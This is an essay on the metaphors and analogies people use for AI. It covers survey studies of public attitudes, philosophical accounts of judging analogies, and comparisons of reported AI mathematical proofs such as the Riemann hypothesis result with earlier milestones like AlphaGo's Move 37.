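To score human-likeness, Cheng and colleagues used a language model that fills in missing words. They hid the word "AI" and compared how likely the model was to fill the gap with a human pronoun or with "it":

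human-likeness = log [ P(he or she) / P(it) ]

A metaphor that scores above zero counts as human-like. "AI is a teacher" scores above zero because "He is a teacher" is a much more probable sentence than "It is a teacher".

For warmth, they started from words that earlier research had classed as warm or cold and converted these into numbers in the same way as the metaphors. Subtracting the average cold word from the average warm word gives a direction, and the score measures how closely a metaphor points along it:

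warmth = cos(metaphor, average warm word − average cold word)

The result can run from −1 to 1. Competence works the same way with a different list of words.

These scores measure word associations, which can differ from what a sentence means. One participant compared AI to a dog that can be gentle and loving but might suddenly bite, and the method scored the comparison as warm.

Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% and average warmth by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. The percentages for warmth and competence make the changes look larger than they were, since neither scale has a natural zero. Warmth rose by only a few hundredths of a point. The fall in competence is also weak evidence that people thought less of AI's abilities, since it partly reflects a drop in comparisons to computers and search engines, whose descriptions score high on competence. Companies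 were also selling chatbots as assistants by then, so people who called AI an assistant may just have been repeating the companies' term.

The participants were different each month, and the share who were white fell from 74% in the first month to 63% in the last. Non-white participants used human-like metaphors more often throughout, so this change probably explains some of the rise in those metaphors, but an 11-point shift is too small to explain most of it.

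| Comparison | Human-likeness | Warmth | Competence | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and non-binary people, against men | Higher | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Non-white participants, against white | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Aged 38 and over, against younger | Higher | No clear difference | Lower | Higher |

Women and non-binary people were more likely than men to compare AI to robots and genies, while men were more likely to compare it to teachers, search engines and computers. Non-white participants more often chose a genie or a god, and white participants more often chose a search engine. Participants over 38 were more likely than younger participants to compare AI to a friend.

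The study's cutoff for older participants is only 38, and it provides little evidence about elderly people. Cheng and colleagues describe their sample as nationally representative, but people aged 65 and over, who are more than a fifth of American adults, made up at most 3% of it in any month. About two-thirds of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, also far above the national figure. The shares in the first table are better read as the views of fairly young, well-educated internet users.

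### Do the metaphors predict trust?

Participants also rated their trust in AI (whether it will be accurate, safe and good for most people) and their willingness to adopt it, for instance by relying on its information or sharing their feelings with it. Cheng and colleagues then checked how much of the variation in these ratings they could predict as they added information about each person.

| Information used | Variation in trust explained | Variation in willingness explained |
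|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, ethnicity, date and AI use | 12% | 10% |
| The same, plus the metaphor's group | 15% | 13% |
| The same, plus warmth, competence and human-likeness | 21% | 18% |

People who called AI a brain or a god trusted it more than their other answers would predict, and people who called it a thief trusted it less. But the first row accounts for more than half of the explained variation in trust, and about four-fifths of all the variation remains unexplained.

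A correlation like this can't show that a metaphor causes an opinion, as the researchers acknowledge. They questioned each person only once, so the opinion may have come first, and people who already distrusted AI may have chosen "thief" because it fit. Both may also have the same cause. For example, an illustrator who finds her drawings in a training set may distrust AI and call it a thief for that reason, but the analysis included no measure of such experiences. Participants also wrote their metaphor before they rated their trust, so some may have adjusted the rating to match the metaphor.

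Cheng and colleagues warn that presenting AI as a friend or an assistant may produce unwarranted trust. An experiment by Chen and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because the video presenting AI as a companion produced the lowest trust in a language model's answers. The two studies measured trust differently, but their results are easy to reconcile if the people who call AI a friend already liked it.

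### How capable people think AI is

Opinion surveys measure views of AI's ability more directly. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Wisconsin-Madison report, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults about generative AI, which produces text or images. The report came out in June 2026, but the answers date from October 2025, a year before OpenAI released its mathematical results.

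| "GenAI systems..." | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| "are capable of producing reliable content" | 48.8% | 26.0% |
| "can only do what humans tell them to do" | 41.5% | 33.3% |
| "can distinguish what is true and false" | 25.6% | 48.4% |
| "can make the right decisions without human supervision" | 22.3% | 52.8% |

Participants had first read a definition that called generative AI "a tool". Tools don't make decisions, so the definition could have influenced answers to the second and fourth statements, though the experiments on single words suggest that it made little difference. Many people had a better reason for doubt from their own experience, as some 53% said that AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real.

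Other surveys compare AI with people. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence*, a poll from 2025 or earlier, Americans rated AI on ten tasks "compared to people who do these things professionally". AI scored highest on translation, with 42% rating it better than professionals and 22% worse. For scientific research the figures were 24% and 39%, and for driving they were 16% and 54%. Driverless taxis already had better safety records than human drivers in the few cities where they operated, but "driving cars" also includes driving in snowstorms and on country lanes.

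In July 2026 YouGov asked 1,110 American citizens whether AI thinks better or worse than various people.

| AI compared with | AI thinks better | AI thinks worse |
|---|---|---|
| The average person | 33% | 29% |
| The average college professor | 30% | 29% |
| The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson | 23% | 27% |
| Barack Obama | 37% | 27% |
| Joe Biden | 51% | 17% |
| Donald Trump | 52% | 19% |

Some of these answers mainly reflect what respondents think of the person AI is compared to. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to rank AI above Trump, and supporters of each party ranked AI further above their opponents than above their own side.

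The near-tie between the average person and the average professor is stranger. Perhaps many people first decide whether a machine can think at all, then give the same answer whoever it is compared with. YouGov learned more by asking about separate skills. On questions of fact, 44% rated AI better than humans and 18% rated it worse. The figures were 33% and 28% for complex reasoning, and 25% and 37% for creativity. People who use AI a lot rated it higher on all three.

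The polls that get the most attention measure how people feel about AI. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys. In the one by the Pew Research Center, 52% of Americans are "more concerned than excited" about AI, 9% are "more excited than concerned", and 37% chose a middle answer. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, cites an AP-NORC poll from October in which 64% said AI is developing too fast. These polls don't measure how capable people think AI is, because a person can worry that AI is too powerful or that employers will use it even though it doesn't work.

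According to the Center for Data Innovation (2024), British adults thought that language models were best at maths and worst at sounding sympathetic. Public First, a polling company, got the same answer from Americans. The pollsters took this as a sign of confusion, and at the time it was, since chatbots wrote sympathetic messages easily and often made arithmetic mistakes. People had apparently reasoned from the computers they knew, which calculate perfectly and show no sympathy. By October 2026 OpenAI's model was proving theorems, so the public's belief about maths turned out to be right, although the reasoning behind it was bad.

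Pollsters have since struggled to keep up with AI's progress. In *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems*, published on 21 November 2026, YouGov asked about problems that defeat the best human mathematicians. The question was in the future tense, although OpenAI's agents had already settled the fluid-flow problem. Someone could answer yes because they know about that proof or because they just expect computers to improve. Asking whether AI has *already* solved such a problem would separate the two groups.

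### Who supplies the comparisons

The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris writes in *VET* (2026) that the heads of AI companies and their investors tend to promise systems that match people at nearly every task. Anthropic wrote the guiding document for its language model Claude in the manner of a parent passing on values to a child.

Researchers supplied many of the best-known comparisons. The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together using statistics without understanding them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and personal computers, which took decades to spread.

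Journalists can change a comparison as they pass it on. In 2023 a group of scientists and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison was about how much attention these dangers deserve, not about what AI could do at the time. Morris argues that headlines turned the statement into a warning that extinction might be near.

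She gives examples rather than counts, so her article can't show which comparisons are most common in the news. *Metaphorical conceptualization of AI in digital discourse* (Esbrí-Blasco, 2024), a study of blog posts from 2017 to 2024, can't show this either. It analyses vivid metaphors, such as AI as a slave or an alien invader, and deliberately leaves out "AI is a tool" as too general. But tools were among the most popular comparisons when Cheng and colleagues let people choose, so anyone who learns about AI metaphors from striking examples will overestimate how often people compare AI to aliens.

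### Hype, doom, denial and normalcy

Morris's main aim is to sort the stories Americans hear about AI by three features, abbreviated as VET. These are valence (whether a story is favourable to AI), effectiveness (how well it presents AI as working) and trajectory (how fast AI is expected to improve, spread and change society). Combinations of these features give four narratives.

| Narrative | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Examples Morris gives |
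|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | Emily Bender, the psychologist Gary Marcus |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor |

Three of the four labels are words that people use about their opponents. The fourth, "normalcy", echoes the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Calling a view "denial" implies that the facts already contradict it, when the analysis is supposed to test whether they do.

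The boxes also leave out people who think AI is powerful and could turn out well or badly. Morris uses Altman and Amodei as examples of hype, but she also lists both as signatories of the extinction statement. Many members of the public are just as hard to classify. In the Wisconsin survey, 65.9% agreed that using AI in science and technology will let humanity push beyond its current limits, and 69.5% agreed that it will have harmful unintended consequences. At least a third must therefore have agreed with both.

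Morris applies different standards of evidence to the four narratives. She argues against Denial by citing specific achievements in programming, medicine and mathematics, which are good evidence that AI is useful. But she argues against Doom by referring to "extremely low-probability events" without showing that the probability is low, even though she reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put it at 10%, 20% or even 50%. She also suggests that people who hold the Denial view contradict themselves when they call AI ineffective but fear that it will spread too quickly. These views are compatible, because companies often buy software that works badly.

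She criticizes Normalcy for expecting change to be too slow. Part of her evidence is that AI has solved old mathematical problems and found serious security flaws, and OpenAI's October results have since strengthened this evidence. But it shows only that the technology is improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with electricity is largely about how long people and businesses take to adopt a technology once it exists. Her evidence on adoption is narrower and comes from software, where AI coding tools have spread rapidly and there have been layoffs and weaker hiring. Against Hype, she points to the slow rollout of self-driving cars, the kind of argument Narayanan and Kapoor would make. AI could well spread faster than they expect and more slowly than Altman expects, but the framework has no way of measuring how fast is realistic.

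The three dimensions are more useful than the four boxes because they separate claims that a comparison can mix. Calling AI a parrot is mainly a claim about its effectiveness, while comparing it to electricity, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, is mainly a claim about its trajectory. An AI proof of a famous theorem is evidence against the parrot claim, but it is very little evidence of how soon a hospital will change the way it works.

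## How to test whether a comparison is apt

A popular comparison can be wrong, and so can one that changes people's minds. It is easier to judge a comparison after writing it out as an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a general form, which comes to this:

1. The source has features P, and it also has Q.
2. The target has features P.
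3. So the target plausibly has Q, or something like Q.

In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets may have inhabitants because they resemble Earth in several ways, such as travelling around the sun. His premises were that the planets share these features with Earth and that Earth has life. Both premises of such an argument can be true and the conclusion still false.

"Plausibly" can mean that the conclusion has become more probable, or only that it deserves a closer look. Charles Darwin claimed little more than the second when he compared natural selection to the way breeders choose which animals to mate. In a letter of 1860, he wrote that this analogy and his other knowledge made the hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree", and that he then tried it out on a large number of facts. People who compare an AI to a great mathematician usually claim more for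 their analogy than Darwin did for his.

### Why counting likenesses fails

The obvious way to judge an analogy is to count, so that support for the conclusion rises with each likeness and falls with each difference. This simple rule is in line with John Stuart Mill's view that every resemblance makes the conclusion somewhat more probable, unless we know it to be irrelevant.

The philosopher Peter Achinstein's analogy between swans and line segments shows what is wrong with this rule. "Has the same colour as" relates swans in the same way that "has the same length as" relates lines. Every swan has the same colour as itself. If one swan matches a second, the second matches the first, and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. The same is true of lines and their lengths. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length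 to be found in groups too.

The three likenesses are real, but they have nothing to do with why swans gather. A chatbot and a tax adviser also have things in common. Both speak English, answer questions and apologise for mistakes, but a longer list of such likenesses wouldn't show whether the chatbot is right about your tax. Counting differences doesn't help either, because whether a difference matters depends on the conclusion. A chatbot's lack of hands matters if the conclusion is that it can cook dinner, but not if the conclusion is that it can translate a letter.

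A similarity can count against the conclusion. The planetary scientist Christopher McKay argued that simple life might exist on Mars, since microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars is more likely to have had life, even though it resembles Antarctica less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to show that Gentner's preference for connected systems is not a reliable standard for judging arguments.

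### What links the likenesses to the conclusion

In the 1960s the philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies as tables, with the source in one column and the target in the other. Each row shows how alike the paired items are, and each column shows what causes what. She borrowed three terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the known similarities, and the negative analogy is the known differences. The neutral analogy is whatever we know about the source but have not yet checked in the target. An argument by analogy draws its conclusion from the neutral analogy, because the other two are already known.

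A comparison between heat and a fluid shows how an item can move from one group to another.

| Fluid | Heat | Around 1800 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flows from high pressure to low | Flows from high temperature to low | Positive | Positive |
| Cannot be created or destroyed | Same? | Neutral | Negative |

Physicists inferred from the first row that heat, too, was a substance whose total amount never changes. By the mid-1800s, James Joule and others had shown that heat and work can be converted into each other.

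Hesse required that the known similarities be causally linked, in the source, to the feature the analogy is used to infer. She also ruled out any analogy whose target turned out to lack an essential feature of the source. On her view, the analogy between heat and a fluid became unacceptable once physicists found that heat is not conserved.

Which features of a comparison are essential depends on the conclusion drawn from it. Comparing heat to a fluid is a bad guide to what heat is, but it remains useful for working out how fast a wall loses heat, because the equations for heat flow have the same mathematical form as those for fluid flow.

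Requiring a known cause to link the shared features to the predicted one is also too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the electricity he produced in his laboratory, including the colour of the light, the crooked path and a smell of sulphur. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory electricity, and he suggested that it would attract lightning too. Franklin knew of no cause connecting this property to the other twelve, but all thirteen had always occurred together in the laboratory. That was enough to justify a test, and he asked only that "the experiment be made."

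Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009) proposed a looser standard. The person making the argument must state clearly how P is connected to Q in the source. The connection can be causal, but it can also be a mathematical proof, an explanation or a statistical pattern. Nothing we know about the target should rule out the same connection there.

One of Bartha's examples comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. Does the cube have the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area? A cube looks like a solid square, but Bartha sets that aside and looks at the proof for rectangles. If the sides are x and y and the perimeter is fixed, then x + y is some constant c, and

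area = x·y = x(c − x)

The slope of this expression is c − 2x, which is zero when x = c/2. At that point both sides equal c/2 and the rectangle is a square.

The proof uses formulas for the area and perimeter, and a theorem about finding the largest value of an expression. Boxes have formulas for volume and surface area, and a version of the theorem covers expressions with two variables. The extra dimension is a large difference, but everything the proof uses has a counterpart in three dimensions. So we should take the guess about cubes seriously, and it is in fact true.

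*Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) gives a shorter version of the test, which considers only the features of the source that the connection depends on. We must know that the target has at least one of these features, and we must not know that it lacks any of them. If an analogy passes, its conclusion is worth investigating, but Bartha does not claim that the conclusion is probably true.

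This test is easy to pass, especially when people know little about the target, because they know of few differences. A comparison for a new AI model can pass on release day and fail a month later as people learn more about the model, even if nobody reasoned badly.

### Norton's objection to rules

The philosopher John Norton argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that it is a mistake to search for general rules for judging analogies. Simple rules let in bad analogies, so philosophers add conditions, but the verdict always depends partly on judgement. The dark plains on the Moon look like seas, and early observers of Mars saw lines that looked like canals. Physicists supposed that light, being a wave, needed a medium to travel through, as sound needs air. That analogy failed even though the link between sound and air is causal. People discovered these mistakes by learning more about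 the Moon, Mars and light, and a general warning against weak analogies would not have helped them.

Norton's alternative is to look for a "fact of analogy", a particular fact that covers both cases and justifies the inference. In 1610 Galileo saw bright points on the dark part of the Moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight. They grew until they joined the bright part. On Earth the same thing happens at dawn, when mountain peaks catch the light before the valleys do. The fact of analogy is that, in both places, straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows. With that fact, Galileo could even calculate how high the mountains were:

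h = √(R² + d²) − R

Here h is the height of a peak, R is the Moon's radius and d is the distance from the edge of the sunlight to the peak when it first lights up. Galileo saw some peaks light up when d was a tenth of R. If R is 1,000 miles, the formula gives a height of almost five miles. Galileo put the highest mountain at about four miles, which compares well with modern measurements.

Galileo's argument hardly depends on Earth. Norton points out that Galileo could just as well have described a person turning their head in a lantern-lit room, since the light reaches the tip of the nose before the rest of the nose.

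Bartha agrees that no universal rule exists, but objects that Norton's account works only when someone already knows a fact that covers both cases. People often use an analogy because they are still looking for such a fact. In the nineteenth century, some physicists compared atoms to tuning forks and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies of light that hydrogen gives off. The idea failed, but it was sensible to check, even though nobody had independent evidence that atoms behaved like tuning forks.

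Bartha's position is more convincing than Norton's for comparisons with AI. No single theory predicts what both mathematicians and language models can prove, and such a theory would make comparing them unnecessary. But Norton is right that facts settle whether a comparison is apt, so people who use Bartha's guidelines to decide which facts matter still need to check them.

### Historical parallels

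Problems with historical comparisons often start with an unclear view of the present. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) to help government officials use history better. They first sort the present situation into what is known, what is unclear and what is presumed. Then they list the likenesses and differences between the present and the past event. According to a review in Small Wars Journal, they illustrate the method with the Truman administration's handling of the Korean War.

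When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Truman thought of the 1930s, when the democracies had failed to stop a series of invasions. He knew that troops had crossed the border, but he only presumed that more attacks would follow elsewhere if nobody resisted this one. Much of the resemblance to the 1930s depended on that presumption. The two cases also differed in plain ways. For example, Korea had been a single country until 1945, and each of its two governments claimed all of it.

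The same sorting works for OpenAI's October release of mathematical results.

| Status | October release |
|---|---|
| Known | The model produced results on fewer than one in ten of the open problems it tried, and OpenAI soon withdrew a few |
| Unclear | How many errors remain, and how many of the proofs contain ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere |
| Presumed | The next model will solve many of the problems that this one could not |

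This sorting makes it easier to see that comparing OpenAI to Ramanujan involves guessing how useful the ideas in the proofs will be. It has to come first because people notice similarities without effort but have to look for differences, and a parallel can sway them as soon as it comes to mind, as it did in Gilovich's experiment.

### Five questions, tried on Reid's planets

The advice of these authors comes down to five questions:

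1. What conclusion does the speaker want to carry over from the source?
2. What leads to that conclusion in the source, and does the target have it too?
3. Which difference would break the connection?
4. Does another source, about as similar, give the opposite answer?
5. What could someone observe that would show which source is the better guide?

Reid concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to suppose that the planets may be "the habitation of various orders of living creatures". The philosopher Susan Stebbing found his argument suggestive because its claim was so modest. Mill seems to have rejected it because we knew so little about the planets. Both were applying the standard advice that a weak conclusion needs less support and that ignorance weakens any analogy. They may both be right, if the argument was good enough to justify looking for life on Mars through a telescope but not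 to justify believing it was there.

Next comes the connection. Reid gave five likenesses, and they differ a great deal in how much they have to do with life.

| Likeness to Earth | Does it help explain life on Earth? | Does the Moon share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Travels around the sun | Yes, by keeping Earth in steady sunlight | Yes, along with Earth |
| Gets its light from the sun | Yes, most life depends on sunlight | Yes |
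| Turns on its axis | Somewhat, by spreading the heat | Yes, slowly |
| Has one or more moons | Perhaps a little, through tides | No |
| Obeys the law of gravitation | Yes, if gravity is strong enough to hold on to air | Yes, but its gravity is weak |

Reid did not claim that every planet shared all five. Astronomers did not discover the moons of Mars until 1877, so he must have been thinking of planets such as Jupiter and Saturn when he mentioned moons.

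Life as we know it needs liquid water, so a planet with the wrong temperature or no air could not support it, even with sunlight. Nobody in 1785 could measure the temperature of another planet, but astronomers knew the planets' relative distances from the sun. Saturn is about nine and a half times as far from the sun as Earth is, and light weakens with the square of the distance, so Saturn gets only about a ninetieth as much sunlight. Mars gets a little under half. Even then, the argument was much weaker for Saturn than for Mars. It passed Bartha's test for Mars, because Mars had sunlight and nobody knew that it lacked anything essential.

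The other planets can also be compared with the Moon, which has four of the five likenesses to Earth that Reid listed but no life. Those four likenesses are therefore poor evidence that a planet has life. Even in Reid's day, there was reason to doubt that anything could live on the Moon, because stars vanish abruptly behind its edge instead of fading, which suggests that it has almost no air.

Measurements of temperature, air and water would show whether a planet is more like Earth or the Moon. Spacecraft have visited all five planets Reid named and found no inhabitants. Venus, the closest to Earth in size, is hot enough at the surface to melt lead. Mars once had rivers, which is a better reason to look for past life there than any of the similarities Reid listed.

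Reid used the planets as an example in a chapter that warns readers about analogies, which he thought stood on a "slippery foundation". He noted that ancient anatomists had made many mistakes about the human body because they mostly dissected animals.

The same questions apply to comparisons with AI. Aaronson's comparison of OpenAI to Ramanujan is memorable because both offered results nobody had asked for. But Ramanujan's formulas were valuable because they led to new mathematics, so the test of the comparison is whether OpenAI's proofs will too. Wilton's tsunami comparison leads to a different conclusion but doesn't contradict Aaronson's, because the proofs could be valuable and still do great damage to mathematics as a profession.

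Two rival comparisons for image generators, which make pictures from written descriptions, imply different things about what these systems contain. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 55 comparisons for AI, describes lawsuits in which the plaintiffs called the systems "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their training pictures. Critics answered that such a system is more like an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting. One way to test both comparisons is to try to get the training pictures back out of the system. If only a few come out, neither comparison fits well.

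The Institute for Law & AI suggests that an analogy cannot, in some sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is fair when an analogy only illustrates a point, but the plaintiffs used theirs to argue that copies of the pictures are inside the system, which is either true or false.

### Whether to use analogies at all

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett (2024) wants people to rely much less on analogies when they debate AI's dangers. He argues that analogies give the impression that someone has a detailed model of how AI works, when often nobody does, and that people choose the ones that suit them. For example, he asks why Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of AI, compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and still tear your face off as an adult, rather than to raising a golden retriever.

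Barnett agrees with Cotra that Google Maps is a bad comparison for AI. Engineers wrote the code that determines what Google Maps does, whereas nobody writes out a language model's behaviour line by line. But he wants people to judge the chimpanzee comparison as strictly, and would prefer that they argue directly from evidence about AI systems. He accepts analogies used to explain an idea or describe a mental picture. He also accepts them as cases in a forecast, as long as the forecaster collects all the relevant cases and not only the convenient ones.

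His advice is easiest to follow when the question is what an existing system can do. For example, researchers can find out whether a model can add by giving it sums, without discussing whether it resembles a parrot or a clever student.

Comparisons are harder to test when the AI system does not exist yet. Kenny Easwaran points out in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning* that people typically use analogies on subjects they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. Barnett offered a picture of the future in which AI systems grow up within human society and largely share its concepts, and he called it a simple extension of existing trends. One reader replied that he had not explained the reasoning behind this picture, whereas an analogy at least lets critics see what the argument is. Barnett had said that the picture was not an argument, but the reply is still a good one, because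 an appeal to "existing trends" can hide as many assumptions as a comparison to chimpanzees can.

Some analogies also have a more limited purpose than Barnett's critics and supporters sometimes assume. The post *analogy bank for ai safety* separates arguments by analogy from examples that only show that something is possible. If someone doubts that any technology can do more harm than good, cigarettes are a sufficient answer, even though they are nothing like a language model. Similarly, Barnett accepts that the chimpanzee shows an animal can be friendly when young and dangerous later, but the example does not show how likely an AI is to turn out the same way.

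Analogies also suggest what to test. The chemist Joseph Priestley called analogy "our best guide in all philosophical investigations", which for him included science. In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann was testing drugs against muscle spasms when he noticed that one, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S. Only morphine had done that before, and the two drugs had similar chemical structures, so he guessed that meperidine might also relieve pain. Researchers tried it on rats, rabbits and dogs before they gave it to people, and it worked. If the guess had been wrong, those tests would have shown it.

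## Comparing AI proofs with milestones in science and games

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's language model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The Associated Press ran the headline *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Within a week others had compared the proof to a celebrated move in the board game Go, the discovery of the atom's structure, a canary in a coal mine and a stockpile of enriched uranium. Judging these comparisons requires knowing roughly what the proof contains and how much of it came from Claude.

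### What Alpöge and Claude proved

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, have no factors except 1 and themselves. They get rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula called the logarithmic integral, li(x), estimates how many there are up to any number x. Up to a trillion, it gives 37,607,950,281. The true count is 37,607,912,018, so the estimate is off by about one part in a million. The Riemann hypothesis guarantees that the error stays small however far one counts:

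|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln(x) / 8π, for every x from 2,657 upwards

Here π(x) means the number of primes up to x, while the π on the right is the usual 3.14. When x is a trillion, the limit is about 1.1 million, and the actual error is 38,263.

Bernhard Riemann arrived at the hypothesis in 1859 by studying the zeta function, which connects the whole numbers to the primes:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

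The Riemann zeta function can be written as a sum over the positive whole numbers or as a product over the primes, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Riemann's hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, apart from some "trivial" ones, lie on the line where the real part of s is ½. If there were any other zeros off this line, the number of primes up to a given point could differ more from the estimated number.

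Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. It also covers a generalised hypothesis, which gives similar control over the primes in sequences such as the numbers ending in 7. The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. Their statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes four checks:

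- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem he proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several independently written programs accepted the logic, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

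Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet understand the proof. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and gave up on what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop" of more than 250,000 pages, as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but doesn't prove any of them outright.

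In a letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge describes how he and Claude divided the work. The timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Alpöge was combining two ideas that worked in a much simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right setting for the full problem. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

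The mathematician Steven Strogatz called Alpöge and Claude "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse", a remark that Romero repeats. The comparison fits the early stage, when Alpöge chose the direction, but it fits the end less well, because a horse cannot leave its jockey behind or suggest a better route. Alpöge's account is the only one available, and he works for the company that sells Claude. Nobody has reported how the same model does on the same problem without a number theorist, or with a less able one. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what Claude can do with an expert than of what it can do alone.

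### Four older milestones

People who hear about the proof can compare it to several earlier events, and the choice affects what they expect to happen next.

| Source | What happened afterwards | What to expect if the Riemann proof is similar |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997 | The machine never did anything else | AI's skill stays within one field |
| AlphaGo plays Move 37, 2016 | Professionals changed how they played | Mathematicians learn new ideas from AI |
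| A computer helps to prove the four-colour theorem, 1976 | Mathematicians argued about whether it was a proof | A long dispute and little insight |
| Andrew Wiles announces a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 1993 | Reviewers found a gap, Wiles repaired it, and others built on his methods | An error, then a great deal of new mathematics |

The comparison with Move 37 comes from the mathematician and broadcaster Kit Yates. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) predicts that people will look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult mental endeavour.

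In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone where professionals would hardly ever play at that stage. AlphaGo estimated that a human would choose the move about once in 10,000 times. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo won that game and won the match four games to one.

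Yates's main conclusion is that AI has overtaken people. AlphaGo's match supports this for Go, because both players had the same board and rules. Mathematics has no such match. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, so Alpöge and Claude together did better than everyone else on this problem. But they were a team, and they may have had a rival in Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician who had been working without AI on a different proof. By his own account, his 940-page manuscript has problems and is far from ready. If he succeeds, the race will have been much closer than the one in Go. OpenAI's October release is better evidence for Yates's conclusion than any single proof, because it covered so much of mathematics, though the model failed on most of the problems it tried.

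The comparison fits better on originality. Experts remember Move 37 because it looked wrong to them but worked. Alpöge singles out a suggestion of Claude's with the same character. The proof uses a chain of "theta lifts", each turning one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum of length X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X. Alpöge thinks this line alone is enough to astonish other mathematicians. So far, only he has expressed this surprise, and the project is his own. Others will be able to judge the idea once they have worked through the proof.

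Professional play after Move 37 is better documented. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They used a strong Go program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the move the program would have made. Human decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these became more closely associated with good play.

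This study used an AI to measure how well people played, so a player who merely memorised a program's usual openings would have scored better. Some of the improvement may therefore be imitation. No single move caused it, either. From 2017 professionals could run strong programs at home and use them to analyse any position, and they must have learned far more from that than from a single game.

That suggests the same thing can happen in mathematics only if mathematicians can understand the proof. A Go player can copy a strange move the next day and find out whether it wins, without knowing why it works. Mathematicians can also use the Riemann hypothesis without understanding its proof, but many had already been doing that for decades by assuming it was true. To get anything new, they need the proof's methods, which have yet to be extracted from 76,000 lines of code.

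In September, after OpenAI's proof about fluid flow, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster wrote, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment." Deep Blue was the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second on chips that IBM had designed for chess, and because it was built for that one game, it couldn't have played draughts. Claude is a general language model that also writes software and answers letters, so anyone who judges it by Deep Blue will underestimate the range of things it can do.

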